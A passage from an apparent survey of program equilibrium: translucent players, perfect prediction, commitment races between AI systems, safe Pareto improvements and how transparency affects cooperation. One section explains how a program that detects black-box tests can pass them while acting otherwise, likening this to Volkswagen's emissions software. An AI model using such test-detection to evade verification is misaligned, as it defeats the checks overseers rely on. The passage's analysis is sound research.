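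If the program will be binding and the driver hasn't read it yet, all three theories agree about which one to write in the desert. Even causal decision theory recommends a program that pays, because submitting it causes the rescue. The theories disagree about a traveller who never submitted a binding program. Functional decision theory recommends that this traveller pay anyway, so under that theory the best choice at the node is the one a good program would have contained. Someone who agrees with Binmore will object that the traveller is giving up 1,000 for a rescue that can no longer be taken away.

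Fourny and colleagues argue that people who take one box and people who take both are equally rational but differ in what they assume would have happened if they had chosen differently. Those who take both assume that the prediction would have been the same, while those who take one assume that it would still have been correct. Fourny and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this.

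For programs, how the predictor works can help decide between these assumptions. If it runs an exact copy of your code on the same input, no program that takes both boxes could have received the prediction "one box". If it instead guesses from your owner's age, you could change your program without changing the prediction.

### Players who believe they might be seen through

Some theorists have tried to include visibility in the definition of rational play, without adding programs or contracts. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, give the example of two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued costs a larger amount *p*. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board first, and believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability *ε* and that the other firm would then sue too. A firm that switches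 to suing gains *r* but expects to lose *pε*, so neither sues if *pε* is greater than *r*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, defecting gains a player 1 and the other's defection costs them 3, so the probability of a leak has to be above 1/3 for neither player to defect.

Halpern and Pass change what counts as a best reply. In the standard definition, a player compares an intended strategy *σ* with an alternative *σ*′ while holding the same belief *μ* about what the others will do. For a translucent player, that belief can change with the strategy. The intended strategy is rational if, for every alternative,

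*u*(*σ*, *μ*) ≥ *u*(*σ*′, *μ*′)

where *μ*′ is what the player believes the others would do if the player switched to *σ*′. If *μ*′ always equals *μ*, this is the standard definition again.

They considered drawing the leaks in a larger tree instead, but that tree would have to include each firm's response to a leak, the leak of that response, the response to that, and so on without limit. The theorist would also need a probability for every leak. And it isn't clear what it means to intend an action if you may change your mind after the next leak. Working with beliefs avoids these difficulties and keeps the original game finite, but the model doesn't explain why a player should hold one belief about the others' reactions rather than another. In a program game, Row can derive those reactions from Column's code.

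Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, work out a condition for cooperation. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other would notice a change of plan with probability *α*, and would then defect. Otherwise the other cooperates with probability *β*. The player therefore expects

- *βb* − *c* from cooperating
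- (1 − *α*)*βb* from defecting

Cooperation is better exactly when *αβb* > *c*. With the payoffs used here, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so *αβ* must be above 1/3. A player who is sure the other will cooperate needs *α* above 1/3, and one who thinks cooperation is 80% likely needs *α* above about 0.42. If *β* is 1/3 or less, even complete visibility isn't enough.

The condition depends on what players believe, whether or not the belief is true. Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments over computers, where players can't see each other's faces. They suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where others often notice a change of plan. They cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies.

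In the hitchhiker problem, translucency gives the traveller a reason to intend to pay, but no reason to pay once in town. In the desert, a traveller who intends to pay expects 999,000. Secretly deciding not to pay is worth (1 − *α*) × 1,000,000, so sticking to the intention is better if *α* is above 0.001. In town, the driver has already acted and can't respond to a change of plan, so the traveller does better by keeping the money.

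People behave somewhat like this in experiments. Capraro and Halpern cite a study by Shafir and Tversky in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice and only 63% when they didn't. Their model predicts more defection when the choice is known, because a player who has already chosen can't react. But it predicts that everyone who knows the choice will defect, and 10% didn't. The model also fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger relative to the cost, but so does a rival model in which people care about others' payoffs. Capraro and Halpern don't claim that translucency is the only explanation, and they had no direct measurement of *α*.

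*Translucent Players* (2014), a longer version of their work, defines an equilibrium for players with such beliefs. Each player's strategy must be rational in the new sense, and their beliefs about the strategies the others actually use must be correct. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. It can't be an equilibrium for one player to cooperate while the other defects, because the cooperator gets −1 and would get at least 0 by defecting, however the other player reacted.

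A program can punish its opponent in ways that a translucent player may not find believable. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 3. Both get the smaller number, and if the numbers differ, whoever named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. A player who names 1 gets exactly 1, while a player who names any other number gets at least 1.5. In a program game, both players can still agree to name 2 by submitting the same program, which names 2 if the two texts match and 1 if they don't. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1.5 instead of 2.

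Halpern and Pass show that this agreement fails if each player believes that the other would remain rational after any switch, believes that the other believes the same, and so on. A rational player never names 1, so neither player fears it as a punishment. With 1 ruled out, naming 2 brings at most 2 and naming 3 brings at least 2.5, so both name 3. If the players believe only that everyone is currently rational, and not that everyone would stay rational after a switch, the punishment can work. The range of possible outcomes is then the same as for programs that don't randomise.

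### Perfect prediction on a game tree

Fourny and colleagues keep the game tree as it is but change how players think about earlier moves. Under backward induction, a player treats the past as fixed and considers only what can still happen. In their model, a player believes earlier players foresaw the present move and would have foreseen a different one just as accurately. Everyone knows in advance how the game will end, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The *perfect prediction equilibrium* is the path that players still follow when they know where it leads.

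Two rules, applied from the root of the tree onwards, are enough to find it:

- Discard an outcome if the player at the current node could move to another branch where every remaining outcome is better for that player. If the player foresaw the discarded outcome, they would avoid it.
- If every remaining outcome on one branch is better for the player than everything on the other branches, the player takes that branch.

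In the hitchhiker's tree, the driver gets 0 by leaving and −100 by driving if the traveller then keeps the money. A driver who foresaw that the traveller would keep the money would leave, so the first rule discards that outcome. The only outcome left after the drive to town is payment, which gives the driver 900. The driver therefore drives, and the traveller pays and gets 999,000 without having signed or submitted anything.

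The method also helps Ann and Ben, whose tree appeared in the second section. By backward induction, Ann stops at once for 2, because Ben would otherwise hand the move back and leave her with 1. Under perfect prediction, the first rule discards the outcomes that give her 1 or 0, because she would have stopped if she had foreseen them. That leaves the outcome with 3 for her and 1 for Ben, so she continues, and Ben ends the game. Ben accepts 1 instead of trying for 2 because he thinks that if he were going to hand the move back, Ann would have known and he would never have had a turn. (The formal definition excludes ties, and Ben gets 0 at two end points, but this tie doesn't affect the result.)

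Perfect prediction and binding, readable code can lead to different outcomes, however. In the bakery game, Incumbent keeps the market and gets 4 if Entrant reads a binding program that fights after entry. Under perfect prediction, the first rule discards the price war, because Entrant would avoid it by staying out. Entrant therefore opens the shop, Incumbent accommodates, and both get 2. The binding threat worked only because of what would have happened at a node that play didn't reach, and Fourny and colleagues make no assumptions about such nodes. In these examples, then, a player can gain under perfect prediction from being predictably willing to pay, but not to fight.

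Fourny and colleagues prove that every finite tree with perfect information, no chance moves and no ties has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium. They also prove that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Backward induction doesn't guarantee this, since Ann and Ben would both have preferred a different outcome to the one it gave them. But the perfect prediction equilibrium isn't always better for everyone than the backward induction outcome, so some players may prefer backward induction.

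The results are weaker when players move at the same time. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the idea to trees in which players can't see every earlier move. Games with simultaneous moves have at most one equilibrium, and some have none. If the Prisoner's Dilemma has one, it must be mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is ruled out because it is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. One player defecting alone is ruled out because the mirror image would then also be an equilibrium, and there can be only one.

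These results depend on a strong extra assumption. Players must be rational and know one another's strategies both in the actual situation and in the situations that would have arisen if somebody had chosen differently. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) calls the two parts of this assumption "necessary rationality" and "necessary knowledge of strategies", and credits the underlying idea to Jean-Pierre Dupuy.

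An obvious objection is that the traveller, once in town, can walk away with the money. Fourny and colleagues answer that a traveller who reasons in their way rules this out, because it contradicts having got the ride. But the driver needs grounds for thinking that the traveller reasons this way, which the equilibrium concept assumes. Readable code could provide those grounds. If the traveller's program applies the two rules, the driver can work through them and see that the program will pay. The program then gets the ride because the driver can tell from the code what it will do in town, just as with a program whose only line is "pay".

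## Threats, first movers and the choice among equilibria

The driver and the traveller both gain if the traveller's program pays, and both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma gain if they cooperate. But agents who read each other's code may want different agreements. The standard example is *Chicken*, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each player either yields or insists.

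| | Column yields | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the opponent insists, a player gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting. If the opponent yields, the player gets 4 by insisting and 3 by yielding. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomisation, in which one player insists and the other yields. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin to choose between insisting and yielding, so they crash a quarter of the time and average 2 each.

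### One answer or a great many

In the tree, the player who commits first gets 4. If Row moves first and Column sees the move, the only outcome of backward induction is that Row insists and Column yields, because Column prefers 1 to 0. If the two act simultaneously, Row can get the same result with a contract move that deletes "yield" from Row's options, since Column reads the contract and yields. Column gains nothing by making a contract later, because Row's contract has already limited Column to a choice between 1 and 0.

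In the program game, the players submit their programs without seeing each other's, so neither moves first. The minmax value is 1, because a player can always yield to an opponent who insists. By the folk theorem for programs, any outcome that independent strategies can produce is an equilibrium outcome if it gives each player at least 1. In one equilibrium, both players submit a program that yields to an exact copy of itself and insists against everything else, and each gets 3. In another, Column always yields and Row insists half the time, which gives Row 3.5 and Column 2. In a third, each program yields with a probability of only 22%. The players then crash about 61% of the time and average 1 each, but a player who switched to another program would get at most 1, because the opponent's program would then always insist.

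Each of these equilibria needs two programs that fit together, and players who choose separately may not produce such a pair. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, therefore let each player hold beliefs about the other's program that may be wrong. Each player submits whatever does best on average given those beliefs. Their example has two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting, but the same thing can happen in Chicken with this program, which I'll label Bluffer:

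> If the opponent's program is exactly "always insist", yield. Otherwise, insist.

Bluffer gets 4 from programs that give way and avoids a crash with programs that insist regardless. But "always insist" gets 4 from Bluffer. Suppose Row expects Column to submit Bluffer with probability *b* and "always insist" otherwise. Row averages 4*b* with "always insist" and at most 1 with any other program, so "always insist" is best when *b* is above 1/4. If Column reasons the same way, both submit "always insist" and get 0, without either program using its full access to the other's code.

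### The race to commit

If players can also choose when to publish their programs, the first to publish a binding one turns the program game into the game tree and gets 4, so each has a reason to hurry. A player who always works out the best reply is especially vulnerable, because their program will yield when it reads that the other player's program is "always insist". Column might be better off with a program that couldn't read Row's, provided Row knew this.

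The forum post *The Commitment Races problem* finds it silly that two supposedly rational agents would race to limit their own options. The race also rewards agents for committing before they have thought things through, and it can end with both drivers throwing out their steering wheels at the same moment. A short delay in communication is enough to cause this, as in Schelling's example of bargaining by post. In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AI systems that cannot yet verify what the other has done each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource.

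Each system could instead promise to drop its demand if it discovers a clash. But as DiGiovanni points out, a system known to back down invites high demands, so each may still prefer to commit unconditionally. Under a rule that commitments become binding only after a fixed period, both sides would have time to notice the clash, but each might wait for the other to withdraw.

One proposed reply is to use programs that refuse to reward such commitments. In Chicken, a version of FairBot could yield if it proves that its opponent yields, and insist otherwise. Two copies both yield and get 3 each, by the same argument from Löb's theorem as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An opponent who reads this program before committing gets 3 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so they gain nothing by committing to insist.

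The program doesn't have to refuse every time to deter an opponent from insisting. If it yields to an insistent opponent with probability *c*, that opponent averages 4*c*, which is less than 3 whenever *c* is below 3/4. A program that yields 74% of the time therefore still deters insistence. If an opponent insists anyway, the program averages 0.74, not much less than the 1 it would get by always yielding.

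Deterrence fails if Row commits without reading Column's program, because refusing then leaves Column worse off and cannot change what Row has already done. Row might even avoid reading the program for this reason. Refusal is also a commitment, so players who adopt it are still competing to establish their policy first.

They must also agree on which demands to refuse. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish bullies, but with slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose two such systems, Row and Column, have 100 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Column considers 50 each fair, and Row asks for 55. If Column always refuses, both get nothing over a difference of 5. If Column instead accepts with a probability just under 50/55, or about 91%, Row averages slightly less than 50 and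 so gains nothing by asking for more. They then end up with nothing only about 9% of the time.

### Does a folk theorem predict anything

A theory that allows both 3 each and a crash in 61% of matches seems to predict almost nothing, and it doesn't help the players settle on an outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) argue in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that players may have to agree on what would happen without a deal before they can agree on a deal. If Row and Column each expect the other to yield, each expects 4 without a deal, and neither will accept one worth 3. A player who expects less may still claim to expect 4. Outsiders have a similar problem. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers whether someone should let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each, and the answer depends on which equilibrium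 they would reach if they played.

Binding code also allows the threats that Selten's subgame perfection rules out. When the two bakers submit programs, there is again an equilibrium in which Incumbent keeps the whole market, and every average of that outcome and a shared market is also an equilibrium outcome.

Selten's objection to the threat applies only if Incumbent, or whoever controls its program, can still reconsider after entry. Binding code can also protect the target of a threat, since Entrant gets a payoff of 2 if it commits first.

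The complaint that there are too many equilibria is harder to answer. The tree model also has too many in infinitely repeated games, and it gives one answer in Chicken only because the theorist has specified who moves first. If the players move simultaneously, Chicken has three equilibria. The folk theorem does rule out some outcomes, such as a crash that is certain to happen. But to choose among the remaining outcomes, a theorist needs some account of how players arrive at their programs.

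### Letting programs compete

One such account treats programs as competitors in a population, where those that earn more become more common. Duclaux and colleagues tried this with eight programs and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used throughout. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, they admitted four others:

- TitForTatBot treats its opponent as the opponent treats CooperateBot.
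- DBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and cooperates with the rest.
- OBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the other seven, including itself.
- EBot defects against CooperateBot, DefectBot and DBot, and cooperates with the rest.

Because players may randomise over these programs, there can be infinitely many equilibria. A computer can still list the *extreme equilibria*, the corner points whose suitable averages give all the others. There are 21 extreme equilibria, which fall into three groups.

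| Extreme equilibria | What each player submits | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) or EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| 4 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it with probability at least 1/9. If a player submits CooperateBot two-thirds of the time and DupocBot one-third, DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, so it averages 2, the same as a cooperator. With any less DupocBot in this mixture, DefectBot would do better than a cooperator.

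To find out which equilibria a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues used *replicator dynamics*. Programs meet at random, and if *x* is a program's share of the population, that share changes at the rate

*x* × (the program's average payoff − the population's average payoff)

They started 1,000 populations with randomly chosen shares, and all of them reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population. In 955, so did both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which earn the same as DupocBot once no program is left to exploit them.

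A population of defectors doesn't last. If a small share *d* of the population is DupocBot and the rest is DefectBot, DupocBot averages 2*d* from meeting its own copies, while DefectBot gets 0. DupocBot therefore spreads, but very slowly at first, because its advantage is proportional to its own share.

The result depends somewhat on which programs enter and on how the researchers fill in the matches that nobody can yet solve. Their main convention is that DupocBot cannot prove, within its limit, that an opponent's search fails. In its matches with DBot and EBot, DupocBot then defects while its opponent cooperates, and gets 3. Under the opposite convention, both players in each match cooperate.

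| Programs admitted | Convention on open cases | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (without CupodBot) | Proof not found | 100% |
| 8 | Proof not found | 100% |
| 8 | Proof found | 95.9% |
| 10 (adds CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot) | Proof not found | 97.5% |
| 12 (also adds CIMCIC and its mirror image, DIMDID) | Proof not found | 100% |

The drop with ten programs comes from DupocTrollBot, which defects against DupocBot and cooperates with everyone else. DefectBot gets a payoff of 3 against it and DupocBot gets 0, which in a few populations made DupocBot so rare that it could hardly recover. Adding CIMCIC, another program that cooperates based on proof, restored cooperation in every run. The opposite convention on open cases also adds two partly cooperative equilibria, but no simulated population settled in either.

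Cooperation survived each of these changes in at least 95% of runs, but the changes were small. Duclaux and colleagues state that their equilibrium claims hold only for the set of programs they chose, and replicator dynamics cannot add to that set. None of the programs cooperates only in return for a larger share, and all 21 equilibria give both players the same payoff. The simulations therefore explain how a population might leave an equilibrium that is bad for everyone, but not how two players in Chicken would decide who gets the payoff of 4.

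### Making conflict cheaper

Players who cannot agree on who should win may still agree to make their disagreement less costly. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the players' programs that leaves nobody worse off, whatever the original programs would have done, and leaves somebody better off in at least one case. If **p** is the original pair of programs and *f*(**p**) the changed pair, then for each player *i*

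*U*ᵢ(*f*(**p**)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(**p**) for every **p**

Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, according to the centre's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. He and Vincent Conitzer published the general theory in 2022. In their version, players have representatives play the game for them and cannot even assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. The players change the representatives' instructions so that the result is better in every case.

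DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10, war would reduce each side's payoff by 3, and party A would have a 70% chance of winning. They could instead hold a lottery for the territory with the same odds.

| | A averages | B averages |
|---|---|---|
| War | 7 − 3 = 4 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Lottery | 7 | 3 |

Both gain 3, and A's chance of winning is still 70%. To arrange this, each side submits a *renegotiation program* that makes the same demand as its original program. If the demands clash and the other program also accepts the lottery, the renegotiation program accepts the result instead of fighting. Against any other program, it behaves like the original. The two sides must agree on the odds, but not on a fair division. DiGiovanni suggests they could honour the outcome of a simulated war.

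A *surrogate goal* does something similar for threats. Suppose an extortionist might threaten to destroy a company's records. The company gives its program the added aim of protecting a worthless file, and makes it as likely to pay for threats against the file as for threats against the records. If deleting the file is slightly easier for the extortionist, the extortionist will threaten the file instead. The company pays as often as before, but if the extortionist carries out the threat, nothing of value is destroyed.

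### When cheaper conflict causes more of it

These schemes can backfire if the players change their demands. Suppose two insistent programs in Chicken toss a coin to decide who yields, so that they average 2.5 each instead of crashing and getting 0. Insisting then becomes dominant, because it gets 2.5 rather than 1 against an insistent opponent and 4 rather than 3 against one who yields. Two players who would both have yielded and got 3 each now both insist and average 2.5.

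Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by improving every outcome in the same proportion. They use a version of Chicken with larger losses from a crash, in which Column can also concede. Conceding gives Row 8 and Column 0, whatever Row does. Column would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives Column more. Instead of choosing actions directly, each player chooses one of two words on paper, "dare" or "swerve". Both have committed in advance to turn each pair of words into actions and payments.

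| Words chosen (Row, Column) | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Column concedes and Row pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Column concedes and Row pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Column concedes and Row pays 4 |

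Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice a player prefers, so daring is no more tempting than before. If the players would choose the same words in both games, the new game leaves neither worse off, and they don't have to agree on which words to choose. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the assumption this requires, which is that players treat games with the same structure alike once the dominated actions are removed.

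No such arrangement exists for the Chicken at the start of this section. The new payoff to Row would have to be *m* times the old one plus *b*. When Row gets 4 and Column gets 1, neither player's payoff can rise without lowering the other's, so Row's 4 must stay at 4. For the same reason, Row's 1 must stay at 1 when Column gets 4. Then 4*m* + *b* = 4 and *m* + *b* = 1, so *m* = 1, *b* = 0, and the crash is still worth 0. Payments between the players don't help either, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a contract with an outside investor, tied to the words the players choose, would make an improvement possible in almost any game.

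### When players have reason to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues instead leave the original programs unchanged and ask whether a player would want to add a willingness to renegotiate. They assume each player is certain that the other won't punish this, meaning that if renegotiation fails, the other's program responds exactly as it would have to the original program.

A player who adds renegotiation gets the same payoff as before if the programs don't agree on an improvement, and at least as much if they do. The player therefore never expects to lose by adding it, and will add it if they prefer to do so when the expected payoffs are equal.

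But the players could still disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the territorial dispute, B might insist on an equal lottery, and if the proposals don't match, the war goes ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program list the outcomes it would accept, and this list can depend on the other program's list. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome such that no other shared outcome is better for both players.

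An outcome is *efficient* if no alternative is better for one player without being worse for the other. In Chicken, the lowest payoff a player gets in any efficient outcome is 1. After a clash, Row can safely add to its list every outcome that gives Column exactly 1 and Row between 1 and 4. Column can do the same with the roles exchanged. Both lists then include the outcome that gives each player 1. The players can achieve these payoffs on average with a lottery in which both yield with probability 1/3 and crash otherwise.

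Under similar assumptions about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players always have reason to extend their lists in this way, and that each player then gets at least as much as they would by giving in completely. They also show that the method can't guarantee more, because players may hold beliefs that leave them at this minimum.

The guaranteed minimum removes the risk of getting 0, but it also reduces the incentive to yield. A player who insists now gets 1 against an insistent opponent, the same as for yielding, and still gets 4 instead of 3 against an opponent who yields. Players who choose their demands with this in mind would both insist and get 1 each, when they might have had 3 each by yielding. The guarantee is therefore an improvement only if it doesn't influence the original demands.

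### What nobody has proved

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda treats this influence as an open problem. DiGiovanni concedes that the published method offers its fallback too freely, even to opponents who bargain harder because they know it is available. Withholding the fallback from such opponents appears to solve this, but nobody has yet formally confirmed that it works. Opponents who refuse to renegotiate might also use a crude test, such as whether a program renegotiates at all, and demand more from every program that does. The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation would then be false.

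The published proofs also assume that players choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but still wants to check the case where one player commits first and announces it. In Chicken, the first player gets 4 in that case.

Each side must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances. Otherwise a program could raise its demands and claim that the higher demands were its original ones. Surrogate goals might need less evidence, because the other side could simply check that the goal had changed. But they may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

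Researchers also disagree about what it means to keep one's demands unchanged. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its opponent agrees to renegotiate, but would have demanded only 50% had it known the opponent would refuse. By one standard the agent has kept its demand unchanged, because the demand doesn't depend on the opponent's decision. A stricter standard counts the demand as changed, because the prospect of a less damaging conflict led the agent to ask for more. If the opponent refuses, the higher demand makes the original, more damaging conflict more likely. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents need to meet the stricter standard.

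## How much must be readable for the prediction to change

Most of the program games described so far give each program the other's complete code. Real agents usually have less information. A company may let outsiders question its AI model but keep the weights secret, and two agents may know only that the same developer built them both. At the other extreme, a player in a game tree learns nothing about the other's program. How much must players learn about each other's programs before cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma?

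### From nothing to the exact code

Duclaux and colleagues describe the scale with a *transparency map*, a rule that specifies what one program learns about another. Both players choose from the same finite set of programs. When Column submits the program *π*, Row's program receives *τ*(*π*), which assigns a probability to each program Column might have submitted. Row's program then chooses an action based on those probabilities, and Column's program does the same with what it learns about Row's.

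If *τ*(*π*) is the same for every *π*, it reveals nothing about *π*, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, as in the base game. If *τ*(*π*) gives *π* a probability of 1, it identifies *π* exactly, as in the program game. Other maps fall in between, such as one that reveals only who wrote a program.

A map can reveal a great deal about a player's code without changing the prediction. Suppose Column can read all of Row's code except one line, and that line can override the rest. Row can then change its action without changing anything Column sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if this is always possible. The player could replace any program it has submitted with one that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player likes, whatever the submitted program learns about the opponent.

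A five-step proof shows that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game. The theorem covers equilibria without randomisation.

1. Take any program equilibrium, and suppose that Row's program plays *a* and Column's plays *b*.
2. Suppose some other action, *x*, would give Row more than *a* does against *b*. Row could then submit a program that looks the same to Column and plays *x*.
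3. Column's program would receive the same input as before, so it would still play *b*, and Row would gain by switching. That can't happen in an equilibrium, so *a* must be a best reply to *b*.
4. By the same argument, *b* is a best reply to *a*. The two actions are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the base game.
5. Conversely, take any Nash equilibrium of the base game and let each player submit a program that always plays their part of it. Neither can gain by switching, because the other's action won't change.

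In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player has undetectable deviations. If that player is Row, the first three steps still apply, so Row must play a best reply, which is to defect. Column would then get −1 by cooperating but at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so Column defects too.

Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as a practical example. Suppose Column can't read Row's program but can see how it responds to a set of test inputs. Row can submit a program that gives the same responses to those inputs and does something else on all others. However many tests Column runs, they don't deter Row if its program can detect them, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests.

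Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 result about employment contracts. An additional signal can help an employer improve a contract only if it gives more information about what the worker did. Likewise, a program can reward or punish its opponent only by using information that changes with the opponent's behavior.

### Programs that are unsure whom they face

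The theorem gives a condition under which transparency makes no difference, but not how much transparency is enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues investigated this with the eight programs from their earlier simulations, adapted to act on probabilities. Each program has a *caution level*, *α*. For every program it might be facing, it works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that one. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least *α*.

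The transparency maps give the most weight to the true opponent and less to programs that are more different from it. If *d* is the difference between two programs, the weight is proportional to

*e*^(−*d*/*T*)

where *T* controls how blurred the picture is. When *T* is close to 0, nearly all the weight falls on the true opponent. When *T* is very large, all eight programs get almost the same weight.

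Duclaux and colleagues measured the difference between two programs in two ways. The behavioral measure counts how many of the eight opponents the programs treat differently. The textual measure counts the insertions, deletions and relabelings of code elements needed to turn one program into the other, relative to the length of the longer program.

For example, suppose the opponent is DupocBot and *T* is 1. The behavioral map gives DupocBot a probability of about 67%. OBot, TitForTatBot and CupodBot each differ from DupocBot against two opponents and get about 9% each, and the other four programs share the remaining 5%. A DupocBot that receives these probabilities would cooperate if it were certain of facing DupocBot, TitForTatBot or CooperateBot. These three have a combined probability of about 77%, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.7 but defects at 0.8.

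The two kinds of map can be compared by their *transparency level*, the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a map removes. The level is 0 if the map reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the opponent exactly. Picking out one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a level of 0.5 here is worth one and a half answers. The table gives the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

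| Caution level | Behavioral map | Textual map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The more cautious the programs are, the more transparency it takes to change the prediction. At a caution level of 1, the prediction changes only if each program can identify its opponent exactly, because every blurred map leaves some probability on all eight programs.

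The change at each threshold was abrupt. With the behavioral map and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level, as it does with full transparency, but no population above the threshold settled on it.

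Below the thresholds, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions all occurred with the behavioral map, at 0.03 for a caution level of 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 for 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 for 0.9. In these cases the game had partly cooperative equilibria, but the shares of CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot kept rising and falling in cycles, and both players cooperated in about 20% of matches.

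Below the thresholds, programs defect because the differences between them are too small to make the other program respond in a way that rewards cooperation. The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain this defection, since at any transparency level above 0 each of the eight programs produces a different set of probabilities and none has an exact lookalike. Cooperation therefore requires a signal that changes with behavior by enough to affect what the other side does.

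The adapted DupocBot can be exploited, since a misleading map may lead it to conclude that a defector is probably a cooperator. Players are also limited to eight programs, so they can't write a new one that resembles DupocBot but defects. If they could, they could fool the textual map more easily, much as they could fool a program that looks for a particular word in its opponent's code.

The clean thresholds also depend on the convention, kept from the earlier simulations, that DupocBot finds no proof in its matches with DBot and EBot. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but for the more cautious programs cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear, and return at higher levels. So more transparency doesn't always mean more cooperation. It helps programs detect defectors, but it also changes the information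 they act on, which may change what they do. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether any general rule relates transparency to cooperation.

### One number may be enough

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. In the paper's simplest example, each player chooses only a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is no greater than that threshold. The number is the difference between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

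Suppose Row chooses a threshold of 1/2 and Column chooses 3/4, so the true difference is 1/4. Row's program cooperates if its error is at most 1/4, which happens with probability 25%. Column's program cooperates if its error is at most 1/2, which happens with probability 50%.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate, and with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here each player gets 2. If Row lowers its threshold to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2, the true difference rises from 0 to *x*. Row's program then defects with probability 2*x*, because its threshold has fallen and the difference it observes has risen. Column's program defects with probability *x*, because only the observed difference has changed for it. Row gains 2*x* from its own defections and loses 3*x* from Column's, so it gets 2 − *x*. Larger reductions lower Row's payoff further, and raising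 the threshold only makes Column's program defect more often. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though neither program has access to any of the other's code.

Any threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it, though they cooperate less often when the threshold is lower. If both thresholds are 0 or less, both programs always defect, and this is an equilibrium too.

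The paper also proves a folk theorem. For any pair of strategies that gives each player at least their minmax value, some measure of difference makes that pair an equilibrium outcome. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both players have submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, and each program punishes the other player when the measure is 1. But this is CliqueBot's test in another form, because whoever designs the measure has to know in advance which programs the players have agreed on. The measure also doesn't have to reflect similarity in any ordinary sense. To sustain an agreement in which Column always cooperates and Row defects a third of the time, it must be 0 for their two different programs and 1 for two copies of Column's program.

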